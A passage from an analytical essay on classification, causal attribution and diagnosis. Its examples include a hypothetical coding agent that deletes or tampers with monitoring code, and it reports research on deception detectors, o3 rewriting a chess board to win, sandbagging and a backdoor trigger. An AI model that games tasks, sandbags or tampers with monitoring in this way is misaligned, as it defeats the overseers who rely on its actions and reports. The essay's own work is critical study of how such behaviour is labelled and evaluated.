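Li and colleagues recommend methods that estimate the probability that a case comes from a different distribution. That is the relevant quantity, but no method can estimate it without assumptions. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) cites recent theorems showing that out-of-distribution detection is not learnable in general without restrictive conditions on the models and on how known and unknown data are related. The table of priors and densities above shows the same dependence on assumptions in a small example.

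### Declining to choose

The oldest remedy is to let the classifier abstain. C. K. Chow worked out the optimal rule in papers of 1957 and 1970. A wrong label gets a penalty of 1, a right one 0 and an abstention c. If the most probable kind has probability p, naming it gives an average penalty of 1 − p, so the classifier should abstain when 1 − p is at least c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses c = 0.2 as an example, so the classifier names a kind only when its probability is above 80%.

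Chow's rule works if the probabilities are right. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that Chow assumed complete knowledge of them, which is rarely available in real problems. A worse problem with a closed-set classifier is that it can give a high probability to something outside its known categories, and the rule will then accept it. The rule would accept the measurement in the earlier example as A, because A got 95%, and would accept a dog as a truck if the network confidently called it one.

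*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a model to abstain. In ambiguity rejection, the model can't tell which known category a case belongs to, because the categories overlap or the model can't capture the boundary between them. In novelty rejection, the case is too unlike anything in the training data, so the model treats it as belonging to none of the known categories.

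An event can be hard to classify because facts are missing or because no existing category fits, and these problems call for different responses. If a programmer told a coding agent to "tidy the folder" and it deleted the logging script, the deletion might be authorised cleaning or tampering. Asking the programmer what the instruction covered could settle it. If the agent instead opened the script four hundred times without changing it, neither label fits, whatever the programmer meant, and the company may need a new category.

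A method that reports the two separately is conformal prediction, which Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, apply to choices between two labels. It tries each label on the new case in turn and calculates what share of all the examples are at least as strange as the new one would be with that label. It keeps every label whose share exceeds a chosen level ε. With ε = 5%, the results might be:

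| Share for A | Share for B | Labels kept | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1% | A | This is A |
| 40% | 30% | A and B | Cannot tell A from B |
| 2% | 1% | None | Neither fits |

If the new case comes from the same source as the examples, the labels kept include the true one with probability 95%. This guarantee applies to all answers together, not to single-label answers alone. Suppose 60% of cases get one label and 1% get none. Every empty answer is an error, so the remaining errors make up 4% of all cases. If these all fall on single-label answers, 6.7% of those answers are wrong.

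The guarantee also no longer holds when a new kind appears, because the case doesn't come from the same source. An empty answer is a reason to suspect a new kind, but ordinary cases sometimes produce empty answers too. The result also depends on how someone chooses to measure strangeness. If the measure used the features of the airplane, cat and truck classifier, most dogs would probably count as clear cases of "cat".

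### Limiting the known kinds, or broadening them

Open-set recognition uses classifiers that allow for inputs of unknown classes. A closed-set classifier assigns every possible input to a known class, even inputs far from any example. *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) describes this as known classes taking up too much space, so that unknown cases fall inside them. *Towards Open World Recognition* (2014) defines open space risk, a measure of this problem, as the share of the space labelled as a given class that lies away from the known data. Training then balances this risk against mistakes on known cases.

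This stops a classifier from calling something a cat merely because it lies far out on the cat side of a line. It doesn't help when an unknown kind falls within the region the cats occupy, as the dogs did.

A classifier can also assign something to a broader category when none of the narrower ones fits. *ProHOC* (2025) arranges categories in a tree, so it can classify a picture of an unfamiliar breed as a dog without choosing a breed. At each branching point, the method gives a probability to every branch and to "none of these". If a picture has a 90% probability of being a dog and, given that it is a dog, a 70% probability of being of no known breed, then "dog of an unknown breed" gets 63%. This label is more useful than a wrong breed or "unknown", which wouldn't distinguish the dog from an airplane.

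Falling back to a broader category requires a sensible hierarchy of categories, and someone must decide how readily the classifier should do it. *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* (2026) notes that many methods rely on adjustable bias parameters for this trade-off. An overseer might prefer "changed monitoring code, type unknown" to a forced choice between cleaning and tampering. But a classifier that falls back too readily will label everything "an action involving files", which is correct but too broad to be useful.

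### Labels that fit the behaviour only

All of these methods assume that people can define the categories and label some examples correctly. This is difficult when different processes produce the same behaviour. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog has misled its owner, but it may have been trying to, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. The same doubt applies to an AI model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice. Its behaviour fits the category "gives wrong answers to Alice", but labelling it "deceives Alice" adds a claim about why the model gives those answers.

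Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. This definition includes the motive, as did the version of "tampering" that required an intention to escape notice, so a false statement alone can't confirm the label. A poker player's bluff qualifies because the player would act differently if they expected the opponent to react differently. To apply the label to a model, researchers need evidence of a similar dependence. They could, for example, change what the model is told about its listener and check whether its answer changes.

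Existing tests often lack such evidence. In one scenario from the MASK benchmark, which measures honesty, the instructions cast the model as a secret service agent with a security breach to hide, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro said they were, which the benchmark would count as dishonest. But it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if narrating a novel. Smith and colleagues suspect that it was writing fiction and not trying to mislead anyone.

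In another test, a user told Gemma 3 that a correct answer would help build a bioweapon and asked it to answer with a single letter. The model often gave a wrong letter and then explained that the error was deliberate. This looks more like an awkward refusal than deception, although Smith and colleagues allow that the model might have been trying to deceive and failed to keep quiet about it.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism of research on "scheming", which they define as "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals". In one study they discuss, models played chess against a strong program, and OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. Summerfield and colleagues accept that as hacking. But the study's definition of a hack also covered unexpected moves, on the grounds that these might be meant to confuse the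 opponent, though they may just be bad moves. In the study that introduced "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, the researchers had told the models to answer wrongly, so the results are equally consistent with models following instructions. Summerfield and colleagues conclude that labels like these need better controls, but not that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models.

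A plainer category that leaves out motive, such as false statements, is enough for some purposes. Developers can measure flattery from behaviour and train against it without settling why a model flatters. But a model that deceives strategically might adapt to such measurements, which is why Smith and colleagues want a detector specifically for strategic deception. False statements include mistakes as well as lies, and separating the two requires knowing what the model believes, which prompts can change. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept to this so firmly that they thought it better to say its belief had changed than that it was lying.

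The chain of thought can supply the missing evidence when a model writes down an intention to mislead. Smith and colleagues think labels based on such statements are sound for 2025 models, but any deception a model doesn't write down would be labelled honest. A detector tested only against those labels might recognise only deception that a model has put into words.

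## What it means to state a cause

Every causal claim, including the claim that an AI system lied in order to mislead someone, rests on a comparison between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. Nobody can observe that alternative, so the evidence has to come from experiments or from a model of how the system works.

### Interventions and counterfactuals

The simplest definition is that one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), this kind of analysis became popular after the philosopher David Lewis published his version in 1973, but decades of discussion have cast doubt on any simple form of it. The definition can fail when a backup would have produced the same outcome. Suppose the coding agent deletes the logging script at 2:05, and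 a scheduled clean-up would have deleted it at 2:10 anyway. The agent clearly deleted the script, but it would have been gone by evening either way. The definition gives the right answer if the outcome is "deleted at 2:05", or if we compare what happens with and without the agent's action while keeping the clean-up off in both cases. A causal claim therefore needs to specify the exact outcome and what stays fixed.

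The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward define causes through interventions. An intervention on a variable X sets its value from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it, and affects the outcome Y only through X. X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y or the probabilities of its values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* contrasts this account with an older theory based on free human action. An intervention doesn't need a human, so a power cut can qualify.

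Interventions matter because observed differences can mislead. Suppose agents delete 40% of old scripts and 5% of new ones, whatever their speed. Suppose also that a company's records cover equal numbers of slow and fast scripts, and that 80% of the slow ones and 20% of the fast ones are old. The records will then show that agents deleted 33% of the slow scripts and 12% of the fast ones. Age accounts for the whole difference, but someone who saw only those two rates might conclude that slowness causes deletion. If the company made a random half of the scripts slow and the other half fast, agents would delete 22.5% of each group. In Pearl's notation, the 33% from the records is P(deleted | slow), and the 22.5% from the experiment is P(deleted | do(slow)).

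A causal graph is a diagram with a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Here, arrows run from age to speed and from age to deletion, but not from speed to deletion. A structural equation sets a variable's value from its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for everything the graph leaves out. It works in one direction only. If Y = X + N, setting X to 2 changes Y, but setting Y to 3 does not change X, even though the equation can be rearranged as X = Y − N.

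A graph with an equation for every variable is a causal model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* explains that such a model can be used to predict the effects of interventions and answer counterfactual questions. To answer a counterfactual question about a single event, we work out the noise from the observed values, change the factor of interest and recompute the variables that depend on it. For example, if Y = X + N, where N is the noise, and we observed that X was 2 and Y was 3, then N was 1, so Y would have been 1 if X had been 0.

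### The strongest anomaly and the root cause

Janzing and colleagues use this equation to show why the most anomalous variable need not be the root cause. X and N are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Someone sets X to 2, which is unusually high, and N is 1, so Y is 3. Y has a standard deviation of √2, so its value is 2.12 standard deviations above its mean (the paper gives 2.2). The outlier scores below use natural logarithms and count deviations in both directions.

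| Observation | Probability of a deviation at least this large | Score |
|---|---|---|
| X = 2 | 4.6% | 3.09 |
| Y = 3 | 3.4% | 3.38 |
| Y = 3, given X = 2 | 31.7% | 1.15 |

The last row gives a conditional outlier score, which measures how unusual a value is given the values of its direct causes. When X is 2, Y should be about 2, and a value of 3 is only one standard deviation away. Y is the strongest anomaly, but its value is not very unusual given X. The departure from normal began at X, so a monitor that reported the strongest anomaly as the root cause would be wrong.

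We have to condition a variable's score on its causes, not its effects. If we know Y is 3, we should expect X to be about 1.5, and the score of X = 2 falls to 0.74. X now looks ordinary, but only because we used its effect, Y, to predict it.

### Dividing an anomaly among its causes

Suppose an alarm goes off when Y's score exceeds 3. If X had been 0, Y would have been 1, with a score of 0.74. If N had been 0, Y would have been 2, with a score of 1.85. The alarm would have stayed silent in either case, so both X and N caused it. Janzing and colleagues measure how much each contributed using Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a joint result among players.

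The calculation gives the probability that Y will be at least 3 in either direction when we hold chosen factors at their observed values and let the rest vary at random.

| Held at observed value | Probability | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| X and N | 100% | 0 |
| X only | 15.9% | 1.84 |
| N only | 2.3% | 3.78 |
| Neither | 3.4% | 3.38 |

When we hold both factors fixed, the outcome is certain and the score is 0. We then release the factors one at a time, until the score reaches its full value of 3.38. We attribute to each factor the change in score that its release produces.

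- If we release N first, N gets 1.84 and X gets the remaining 1.54.
- If we release X first, X gets 3.78 and N gets −0.40.

N's share can be negative because, when N is held at 1, X must reach 2 on its own. When N can vary, a larger N can make up for a smaller X, so an extreme Y is slightly more probable.

The shares depend heavily on which factor we release first. Releasing N first makes N look like the larger contributor, while releasing X first gives X more than the entire score. Both factors act on Y together, so we have no reason to prefer either order. The Shapley value averages over the two orders, which gives X about 2.66 and N about 0.72, for a total of 3.38. Averaging is a fair convention, but an experiment could not measure the resulting shares directly.

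### Tests on larger systems

Janzing and colleagues tested conditional scores on 190 random causal graphs. Each had 18 variables, most of them related by non-linear equations, and each variable had a 15% chance of a disturbance that shifted its noise by a set number of standard deviations. Conditional scores consistently identified the disturbed variables better than ordinary scores. The test somewhat favours conditional scores because every disturbance was an unusual noise value, which these scores are meant to detect. The researchers also supplied the correct graph.

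They then looked at daily flows in three English rivers that join just above a measuring station. On 16 March 2019, the flow at the station was 9.58 standard deviations from its mean, but only 2.39 from the value predicted from the upstream flows. Most of the anomaly had therefore come from upstream. Three days earlier, the conditional scores had been very high at that station and at the three upstream. Janzing and colleagues suggest that heavy rain may explain this. Their graph doesn't include rain, and the method can't attribute an anomaly to a cause that is missing from the graph, so a single storm would appear as four separate root causes.

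A mild anomaly can cause a more extreme one, but Janzing and colleagues prove that large increases are rare. Among cases where X scores at least c, the chance that Y scores c + 3 or more is at most 5%. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a related result for their universal test: if only one variable's mechanism (the rule that sets it from its causes) behaved abnormally, no variable in the system can score more than a constant above that variable's conditional score.

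The root cause may still look milder than its effect when we ignore its own causes. In one of their examples, X₂ = 2X₁ + E₂ and X₃ = X₁ − X₂ + E₃, where X₁ and the two noise terms have standard deviation 1. Suppose a disturbance raises X₂ to 6 while X₁ and E₃ are 0, so that X₃ is −6. Then X₂ is 2.7 standard deviations from its mean and X₃ is 3.5 from its own, although X₂ is the root cause. Given X₁, however, X₂ is 6 standard deviations from what we should expect. (The paper gives the variances of X₂ and X₃ as 3 and 2, where its equations imply 5 and 3, but its conclusion is unaffected.)

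Sometimes the root cause doesn't look unusual. Ebtekar and colleagues built a chain of four variables, each equal to the one before plus a random ten-digit decimal. In each run they cut one of these decimals to a single digit. Unless the cut was at the start of the chain, every value still looked ordinary by itself, but the altered variable shared nearly all its digits with the one before it. A compression program that exploits such repetition identified the altered variable in all 100 runs.

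These results on attribution assume that the input is independent of the mechanism. Suppose a device compares its input with a stored random password and outputs a zero wherever the two match. If someone enters the password, the device outputs only zeros. This output is anomalous, even though the input looks like any other random string and the device is working normally. Ebtekar and colleagues use a similar example to show that an anomaly can't always be attributed to either the input or the mechanism. Here the cause is the match between them. The same may be true when an attacker designs a trigger for a backdoored model.

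Shapley values also require a lot of computing. Two factors need the four probabilities in the table above, but 50 factors need more than a quadrillion, so researchers usually work with a sample. *Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients instead. The method moves the noise values in small steps between the anomalous case and normal ones, and adds up how much each factor's movement changes the log of the outcome's probability density. A simplified version, with a straight path from X = 2, N = 1 to X = 0, N = 0, gives X two-thirds of the total and N one-third. The Shapley shares were 79% and 21%, so two reasonable rules can divide the same event differently.

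Nguyen and colleagues ran their gradient method on 100 random graphs with one to three root causes each. It scored 85.0 for ranking the causes, where 100 is a perfect ranking. The Shapley method scored 58.6, and ranking variables by how unusual they were scored 41.6. On simulated delays in an online shop's cloud services, the gradient method scored 92.1, the Shapley method 92.2, and ranking by unusualness 43.8. The gradient method's advantage over the Shapley method therefore depends on the system.

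### When the graph is wrong

All of these methods assume a causal graph that is correct and still holds during the anomaly. In the example of X and Y, observations alone can't establish which way the arrow points. If Y came first, with variance 2, and X were half of Y plus noise with variance 1/2, the two variables would have the same joint distribution as before. Y would then have no cause in the graph and would keep its score of 3.38, while X would score 0.74 given Y, so the root cause would be Y instead of X. Setting X by hand and checking whether Y changes would distinguish the two models.

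In many systems, engineers know from the design which way the arrows in the causal graph point. Where they don't, they can try to estimate the graph. Yokoyama, Shingaki and colleagues (2024) do this in *Causal-discovery-based root-cause analysis*. In one simulation, they disturbed one input of a forecasting system and looked for the source of the resulting error. Five methods that ignored causal structure almost never found it. Most of them pointed to a different input, which predicted the outcome better but had only passed the disturbance on. The method that used the estimated graph gave the highest share to the disturbed input.

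Yokoyama and colleagues also added one to three false arrows to a correct graph of four variables. The number of false arrows made almost no difference to accuracy, which ranged from about 65% for small disturbances to 99% for large ones. This is encouraging, but the test was mild, because a fitted equation can give a false arrow a weight near zero, whereas it has no comparable way to make up for a missing arrow. Both Yokoyama's group and Nguyen's assume that no hidden factor influences several variables at once, the way the rain probably influenced the rivers.

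A correct graph can become incorrect when something breaks. Suppose a pump delivers far less water than its motor speed predicts. The low flow may be a rare value within the pump's normal variation, or a worker may have disconnected the pump from the motor, in which case the old equation no longer applies. Janzing and colleagues point out that a high conditional score is evidence against the assumption that the usual structure still holds. The score locates the anomaly at the pump but can't distinguish a rare value from a changed mechanism.

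### Two logics of diagnosis

People who repair devices often know how a device is designed but not how likely each fault is. Computer scientists in the 1980s developed logical methods for this situation. In these methods, a "diagnosis" is a set of faults that could account for the observations.

*A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) gives the standard definition of consistency-based diagnosis. The method starts from a contradiction between what a device did and what it would do if every component worked. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components whose failure would remove the contradiction, assuming that all the others work. Minimal means that no smaller part of the set would be enough.

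de Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, illustrate the idea with a circuit of three multipliers and two adders:

- Multipliers M1, M2 and M3 should each output 6.
- Adder A1 adds the outputs of M1 and M2, so it should give 12.
- Adder A2 adds the outputs of M2 and M3, so it should also give 12.

A1 gives 10 and A2 gives 12. M2 can't be the only faulty part, because an output of 4 from M2 would explain the 10 but would also reduce A2's result to 10. Four minimal diagnoses remain:

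| Faulty components | How they could give 10 and 12 |
|---|---|
| A1 | A1 adds 6 and 6 and gets 10 |
| M1 | M1 outputs 4 |
| M2 and M3 | M2 outputs 4 and M3 outputs 8 |
| M2 and A2 | M2 outputs 4, and A2 adds 4 and 6 and gets 12 |

Further faults could accompany any of these, so 27 of the 32 possible combinations of working and faulty components are consistent with the two readings. If each component independently has a 1% chance of being faulty, A1 alone and M1 alone are equally probable, and each is 99 times as probable as either pair, before we consider the particular wrong numbers. De Kleer and Williams therefore recommend measuring the output of M1 next. If it is 4, M1 is faulty, and if it is 6, A1 is the component most likely to be faulty.

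Consistency-based diagnosis allows a faulty component to do anything. Assuming that A1 is faulty removes the contradiction, but it doesn't imply that A1 would give 10 instead of 7. Abductive diagnosis requires the assumed faults to entail the symptoms, so it needs a description of how a component behaves under each fault. Poole's *Normality and Faults in Logic-Based Diagnosis* compares the two approaches on two batteries connected in series. A good battery supplies between 1.2 and 1.6 volts, a flat one between 0.3 and 1.2, and a shorted one 0.

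Suppose the pair supplies 1.456 volts. Without the descriptions of faults, consistency-based diagnosis gives two answers, that the first battery is faulty or that the second is. Abductive diagnosis gives three: the first is shorted, the second is shorted, or both are flat. Reiter's rule leaves out the last because one faulty battery is enough to remove the contradiction, even though two batteries used together may well have run down together.

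Abduction can find only the faults on its list. Poole then considers a new problem, in which someone has installed small batteries that supply between 0.5 and 0.8 volts. Two of these could also give 1.456 volts, but the abductive method can't produce that diagnosis until somebody adds small batteries to the list. Classifiers that always choose a known category have the same weakness.

The better method therefore depends on how much we know about the system. *A spectrum of logical definitions of model-based diagnosis* (Console and Torasso, 1991) describes a range of definitions that combine the two methods, and relates how strict each definition is to how complete the model is. *Abductive and Consistency-Based Diagnosis Revisited* (Theseider Dupré) shows that the two methods give the same diagnoses when the model predicts an exact value for everything we can observe. The battery model doesn't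 predict exact values, because "flat" covers a range of voltages.

Both methods produce candidates, and choosing between those candidates takes more evidence. A technician could intervene by replacing A1, then run the circuit again with the same inputs. If the result changed from 10 to 12, the claim that A1 was responsible would have passed a counterfactual test.

### The level and the contrast

A diagnosis can't be more detailed than the model behind it. De Kleer and Williams write that the possible faults listed for each component set the "grain size" of the diagnosis. An engineer using their circuit model can trace a failure to a faulty multiplier, but not to the power surge that damaged it.

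An AI system's behaviour has causes at several stages. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. The weights and the prompt (the text the model receives) together produce the activations, which contain the model's internal representations and lead to the action. If a model deletes a script, claims that the prompt, the representations and the training caused the deletion can all be true, because they concern different points along one causal path.

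| Level | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Remove the instruction to speed up the tests | The trained model and the files |
| Internal representations | Suppress the activations that represent the delay | The weights and the prompt |
| Training | Train another model without a reward for speed | The prompt and the files |

Many models choose their words partly at random, so one run may end in a deletion and the next may not. A test therefore has to compare rates over many runs. Suppose developers train two versions of the agent, one with a reward for speed and one without, and run both with and without the instruction to speed up the tests. They find these rates of deletion:

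| | Told to speed up the tests | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for speed in training | 60% | 3% |
| Not rewarded for speed | 2% | 1% |

A team that uses only the first version will find that the instruction raises the rate from 3% to 60%, and may report that the prompt caused the deletions. A team that gives both versions the same instruction will find that the reward raises the rate from 2% to 60%, and may report that training caused them. Both teams are right, and neither the instruction nor the reward has much effect without the other. The share credited to each again depends on the order in which they are added. The reward accounts for 58 percentage points if it is added last, but only 2 if it is added first.

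The rates also support a claim about individual runs. Of every 100 runs with the reward and the instruction, 60 end in deletion, and at most 3 of those 60 would have ended that way without the instruction. So if we pick one of these deletions at random, there is at least a 95% chance that the instruction made the difference. A factor that raised the rate from 50% to 60% would also be a cause, but it might have made no difference in five-sixths of the deletions.

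A causal claim also depends on which alternative the outcome is compared with. The instruction to work faster may explain why the agent deleted the script instead of leaving it alone, but it doesn't explain why the agent didn't ask permission first. That may depend on whether anyone had told it to ask. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* describes how researchers who use causal models often treat causes and effects as the values of variables. This makes the alternatives explicit, because "deleted" becomes one of several possible values, which might also include "left alone" and "asked first".

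The choice of comparison determines what can be a root cause. If the reference distribution is the same agent's 2,000 earlier runs, all of them used the same weights as this run, so training can't explain why this run was abnormal, though something in the prompt or the files might. If the reference distribution is other companies' agents on the same task, they all have the same prompt, and training becomes a possible root cause. An overseer can't check a report's claim that training was "the cause" of the deletion without knowing which comparison the report made.

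## When a medical diagnosis explains and when it only names

A medical diagnosis is a category claim because it places a patient's illness under a defined heading. Some headings also identify a possible cause of the symptoms. "Heart attack" means that heart muscle has died for lack of blood, which can cause chest pain. "Non-cardiac chest pain" is also a diagnosis, but it only names the pain and rules out the heart as the cause.

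### From a sign to a cause

Symptoms are what a patient reports, and signs are what a doctor observes. A syndrome is a set of symptoms and signs that tend to occur together. A disease, in the strict sense, is an underlying abnormality that can produce them. Saying that the disease produced a particular patient's symptoms is a further claim.

*The causal explanatory functions of medical diagnoses* (Maung, 2016) gives an example in which every step from cause to symptoms is known. A patient develops abdominal obesity, weak muscles and fragile skin, and the cause turns out to be a lung tumour. With depression, doctors can usually identify only the syndrome, not its cause.

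| Step | Lung tumour | Depression |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms and signs | Abdominal obesity, weak muscles, fragile skin | Low mood, poor concentration, fatigue, insomnia |
| Syndrome | Cushing's syndrome | Major depressive disorder |
| Disease | Small cell lung cancer | No single underlying disease known |
| Cause in this patient | The tumour secretes the hormone ACTH, so the adrenal glands release cortisol, which alters how the body handles fat and protein | Not established |

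Each step needs evidence that the one before it doesn't supply. Long-term use of steroid tablets can also cause Cushing's syndrome, so recognising the syndrome doesn't show that there is a tumour. Finding a tumour doesn't settle the cause either, since a patient on steroids might have a tumour that secretes no hormone. A high level of ACTH would be evidence against the tablets as the cause, because they suppress ACTH. If the patient's cortisol then fell as treatment shrank the tumour, the causal claim would have passed a counterfactual test.

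### Why fitting a general law is not enough

Maung asks what makes a diagnosis an explanation of a patient's symptoms. He begins with the philosopher Carl Hempel's theory that we explain an event by deriving it from a general law. Applied to a patient with swollen legs, the derivation would be:

1. Everyone with heart failure has swollen legs.
2. This patient has heart failure.
3. Therefore this patient has swollen legs.

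The first line is false, because some people with heart failure have no swelling. Hempel allowed a weaker version for such cases, in which the law holds for a high proportion of patients rather than all of them, and so makes the symptom probable.

Maung objects to the weaker version because a symptom can fit a true generalisation that has nothing to do with why the patient has the symptom. Strokes on the left side of the brain often paralyse the right side of the body. If cerebral palsy has paralysed a man's right side since childhood and he then has such a stroke, the generalisation covers him, but the stroke doesn't explain his paralysis. A correlation can also mislead when two conditions share a cause. Calf pain is more common in people with a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, because a clot in a deep leg vein can cause both.

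These cases suggest that the law has to be causal, but Maung argues that even a causal law isn't enough. He takes an example from the philosopher Margherita Benzi, in which a patient with long-standing heart failure develops swollen legs because of acute kidney disease. Heart failure does cause swollen legs, and among patients who see a family doctor it does so more often than kidney disease, but it didn't cause the swelling in this patient. Maung therefore accepts Benzi's conclusion that a diagnosis explains symptoms by identifying their actual cause in the individual case.

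A defender of general laws could make the law more specific, for example by limiting it to elderly diabetic smokers with protein in their urine. Maung replies that we may never know all the relevant details, and that a law that included them all would amount to a description of one patient. He agrees that a doctor can reasonably act on the most likely cause when better tests aren't available. But if heart failure accounts for 80 of every 100 cases like this one, a doctor who always diagnoses heart failure will be right 80 times and will have explained nothing for the other 20 patients.

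His last requirement is a mechanism. "Lung cancer" may correctly name the cause of somebody's fragile skin, but the connection is baffling to anyone who doesn't know about ACTH and cortisol. Doctors learn about these from physiology, not from the diagnosis. A causal claim can still be true and well supported without a known mechanism, since a patient's recovery after treatment of the tumour would be good evidence even if nobody had heard of ACTH. But a known mechanism makes the claim more credible and gives doctors more places to intervene. In heart failure, for example, they can use one drug against the hormones that constrict blood vessels and another against the retention of salt and water.

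### One name for several causes

In *Diagnosis and causal explanation in psychiatry* (2016), Maung considers what happens if a diagnosis has no single cause behind it. Different symptoms can have the same cause, as in syphilis, where one bacterium can produce ulcers, heart disease or paralysis. Remote causes can also differ without this being a problem. Smoking, obesity and inherited risk all contribute to heart attacks, but every heart attack involves the death of heart muscle.

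Depression may have no such common point. Maung cites estimates that up to half of cases don't involve disturbance of the body's main stress-hormone system, and that up to two-thirds may be unrelated to underactive serotonin signalling. He also quotes the philosopher Dominic Murphy, who doubts that the same causes explain an irritable adolescent who sleeps late and diets frantically and a sad middle-aged man who hardly sleeps and eats more and more, though both could be diagnosed with depression. Researchers might still find a common process. If they don't, Maung argues, the diagnosis will indicate a range of possible causes but not which one produced the patient's illness.

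He thinks such a diagnosis can still provide three sorts of causal information. It can exclude some causes, because doctors are supposed to rule out conditions such as thyroid disease before diagnosing depression. They don't always do so, and they often diagnose depression alongside multiple sclerosis (MS) even when the MS may be causing the low mood.

A diagnosis can also narrow the possible causes. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that "rheumatoid arthritis or lupus" gives two possible explanations of joint pain, one of them correct, rather than a single explanation. Maung answers that "autoimmune disease" covers both and still helps, because it suggests which treatments and blood tests to try. Kim seems right that the cause remains unidentified, but Maung also seems right that the doctor has learned something about it. Maung concedes that this benefit is modest for depression, because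 nobody can list all the possible causes or reliably match them to patients.

The symptoms may also cause one another. Fatigue can make it hard to concentrate, which leads to worry, sleepless nights and more fatigue. A diagnosis that identifies such a loop would explain why the symptoms persist together, even if no hidden disease causes them. Maung finds this explanation less plausible for schizophrenia, where it isn't obvious why hallucinations would cause blunted emotions.

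### Whether depression causes low mood

Kajanoja and Valtonen examined how health organisations describe depression to the public in *A Descriptive Diagnosis or a Causal Explanation?* (2024). They searched Google in private browsing mode for four phrases, such as "What is depression?", and took the first 30 results from health organisations in English-speaking Western countries. The results came from governments (13), non-governmental organisations (9), psychiatric associations (3), universities (3) and United Nations bodies (2).

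They sorted the wording into three classes: causal (such as "depression causes low mood"), descriptive ("depression describes a pattern that includes low mood") and unspecified ("people with depression experience low mood"). They counted 16 sites as causal, 14 as unspecified and none as descriptive. The causal sites included the American Psychiatric Association's, which said that "depression causes feelings of sadness and/or a loss of interest".

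The figure of 16 is uncertain. The methods section puts sites with both causal and descriptive wording in the unspecified class, but the results section counts them as causal. Kajanoja did the analysis alone, so we don't know whether a second person would have sorted the sites the same way. Some classifications are debatable, such as treating "affects how you feel" as a causal claim about symptoms.

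Kajanoja and Valtonen object that the causal wording is circular. A lung tumour can cause a cough because a person can have either one without the other. But they argue that depression is only a name for its symptoms, so it cannot cause low mood, just as "headache" cannot cause a pain in the head.

The psychiatrist Awais Aftab replies in *The Explanatory Value of Descriptive Diagnosis* that the official criteria help clinicians recognise depression but don't make up the whole condition, which has further symptoms and a poorly understood network of causes. A diagnosis also links the patient to research on how similar cases develop and respond to treatment. It follows an evaluation that could have ended differently, since someone with low mood may turn out to have an alcohol problem. Aftab compares "depression causes low mood" with "the recession caused high unemployment", which is informative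 even though high unemployment is part of a recession.

The charge of circularity holds for the whole set of symptoms but is weaker for any one of them. Kajanoja and Valtonen themselves describe the criteria as requiring either low mood or a loss of interest, so a patient can have depression without low mood. "She can't sleep because she is depressed" is therefore not a tautology. It may mean that her insomnia belongs with her other symptoms rather than with, say, her drinking.

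That is useful, but it is mostly classification. Aftab's reply shows that a descriptive diagnosis can inform a patient and guide treatment, but not that something called depression caused the insomnia. To establish that, somebody would have to identify a part of the causal network, such as her worrying, and show that she sleeps better when it changes.

The two sides are closer on how to talk to patients. Aftab concedes that loose causal wording leads people to imagine a separate disease process behind the symptoms, and he wants doctors to be explicit about the limits of descriptive diagnoses. He also points out that Kajanoja and Valtonen ask for pure description but then suggest that health authorities might present depression as an adaptive response to adversity, which is itself a disputed claim about causes. Their worry that circular wording harms patients is plausible, but they acknowledge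 that they know of no study that has tested it directly.

### What people take a diagnosis to mean

*Are Symptom Clusters Explanatory?*, by Wilkenfeld, Asselin and Lombrozo, reports three online experiments on whether people accept diagnoses as explanations. In the first, 53 American adults rated their agreement with sentences such as "Alex experiences hallucinations because she has schizophrenia" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Sentences about mental disorders averaged 6.14 and those about physical diseases 6.35, a difference that was not statistically significant. Sentences that attributed a symptom to an unrelated disease averaged 1.87.

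The second experiment used invented disorders on an alien planet, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. One group read that doctors based the diagnosis on a particular cause. Another read that doctors based it on a cluster of symptoms, which could have different causes in different patients and even within one patient. A third read that doctors drew the name of the disorder out of a hat. The 141 participants rated the disorder as most explanatory when it had a specified cause and least explanatory when its name was drawn at random. Ratings for the symptom cluster were in between, close to the middle of the scale.

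Many people in the symptom group thought a common cause was likely even though the text had denied it. The more likely they thought it was, the higher they rated the explanation. Once Wilkenfeld and colleagues took this belief into account, the advantage of a specified cause over a symptom cluster was no longer significant. Names drawn from a hat were still rated lower, so belief in a common cause didn't fully explain the ratings.

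The third experiment tested whether a cluster seems explanatory because there is a good reason to group the symptoms. Some of the 92 participants read that doctors had grouped the symptoms because the patients faced similar risks and needed similar treatment. Others read that the grouping was a historical accident. The average ratings were almost identical, at 3.81 and 3.88.

The experiments suggest that many people hear a diagnosis as a claim about a hidden cause, and that a plain denial doesn't always correct them. But the researchers excluded 67 people from the second experiment and 59 from the third, mostly for failing checks on attention or comprehension. In the second, the specified-cause group lost the most people and ended with 34, compared with 53 and 54 in the other groups, so the groups may have differed in more than what they read.

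### When the search stops too early

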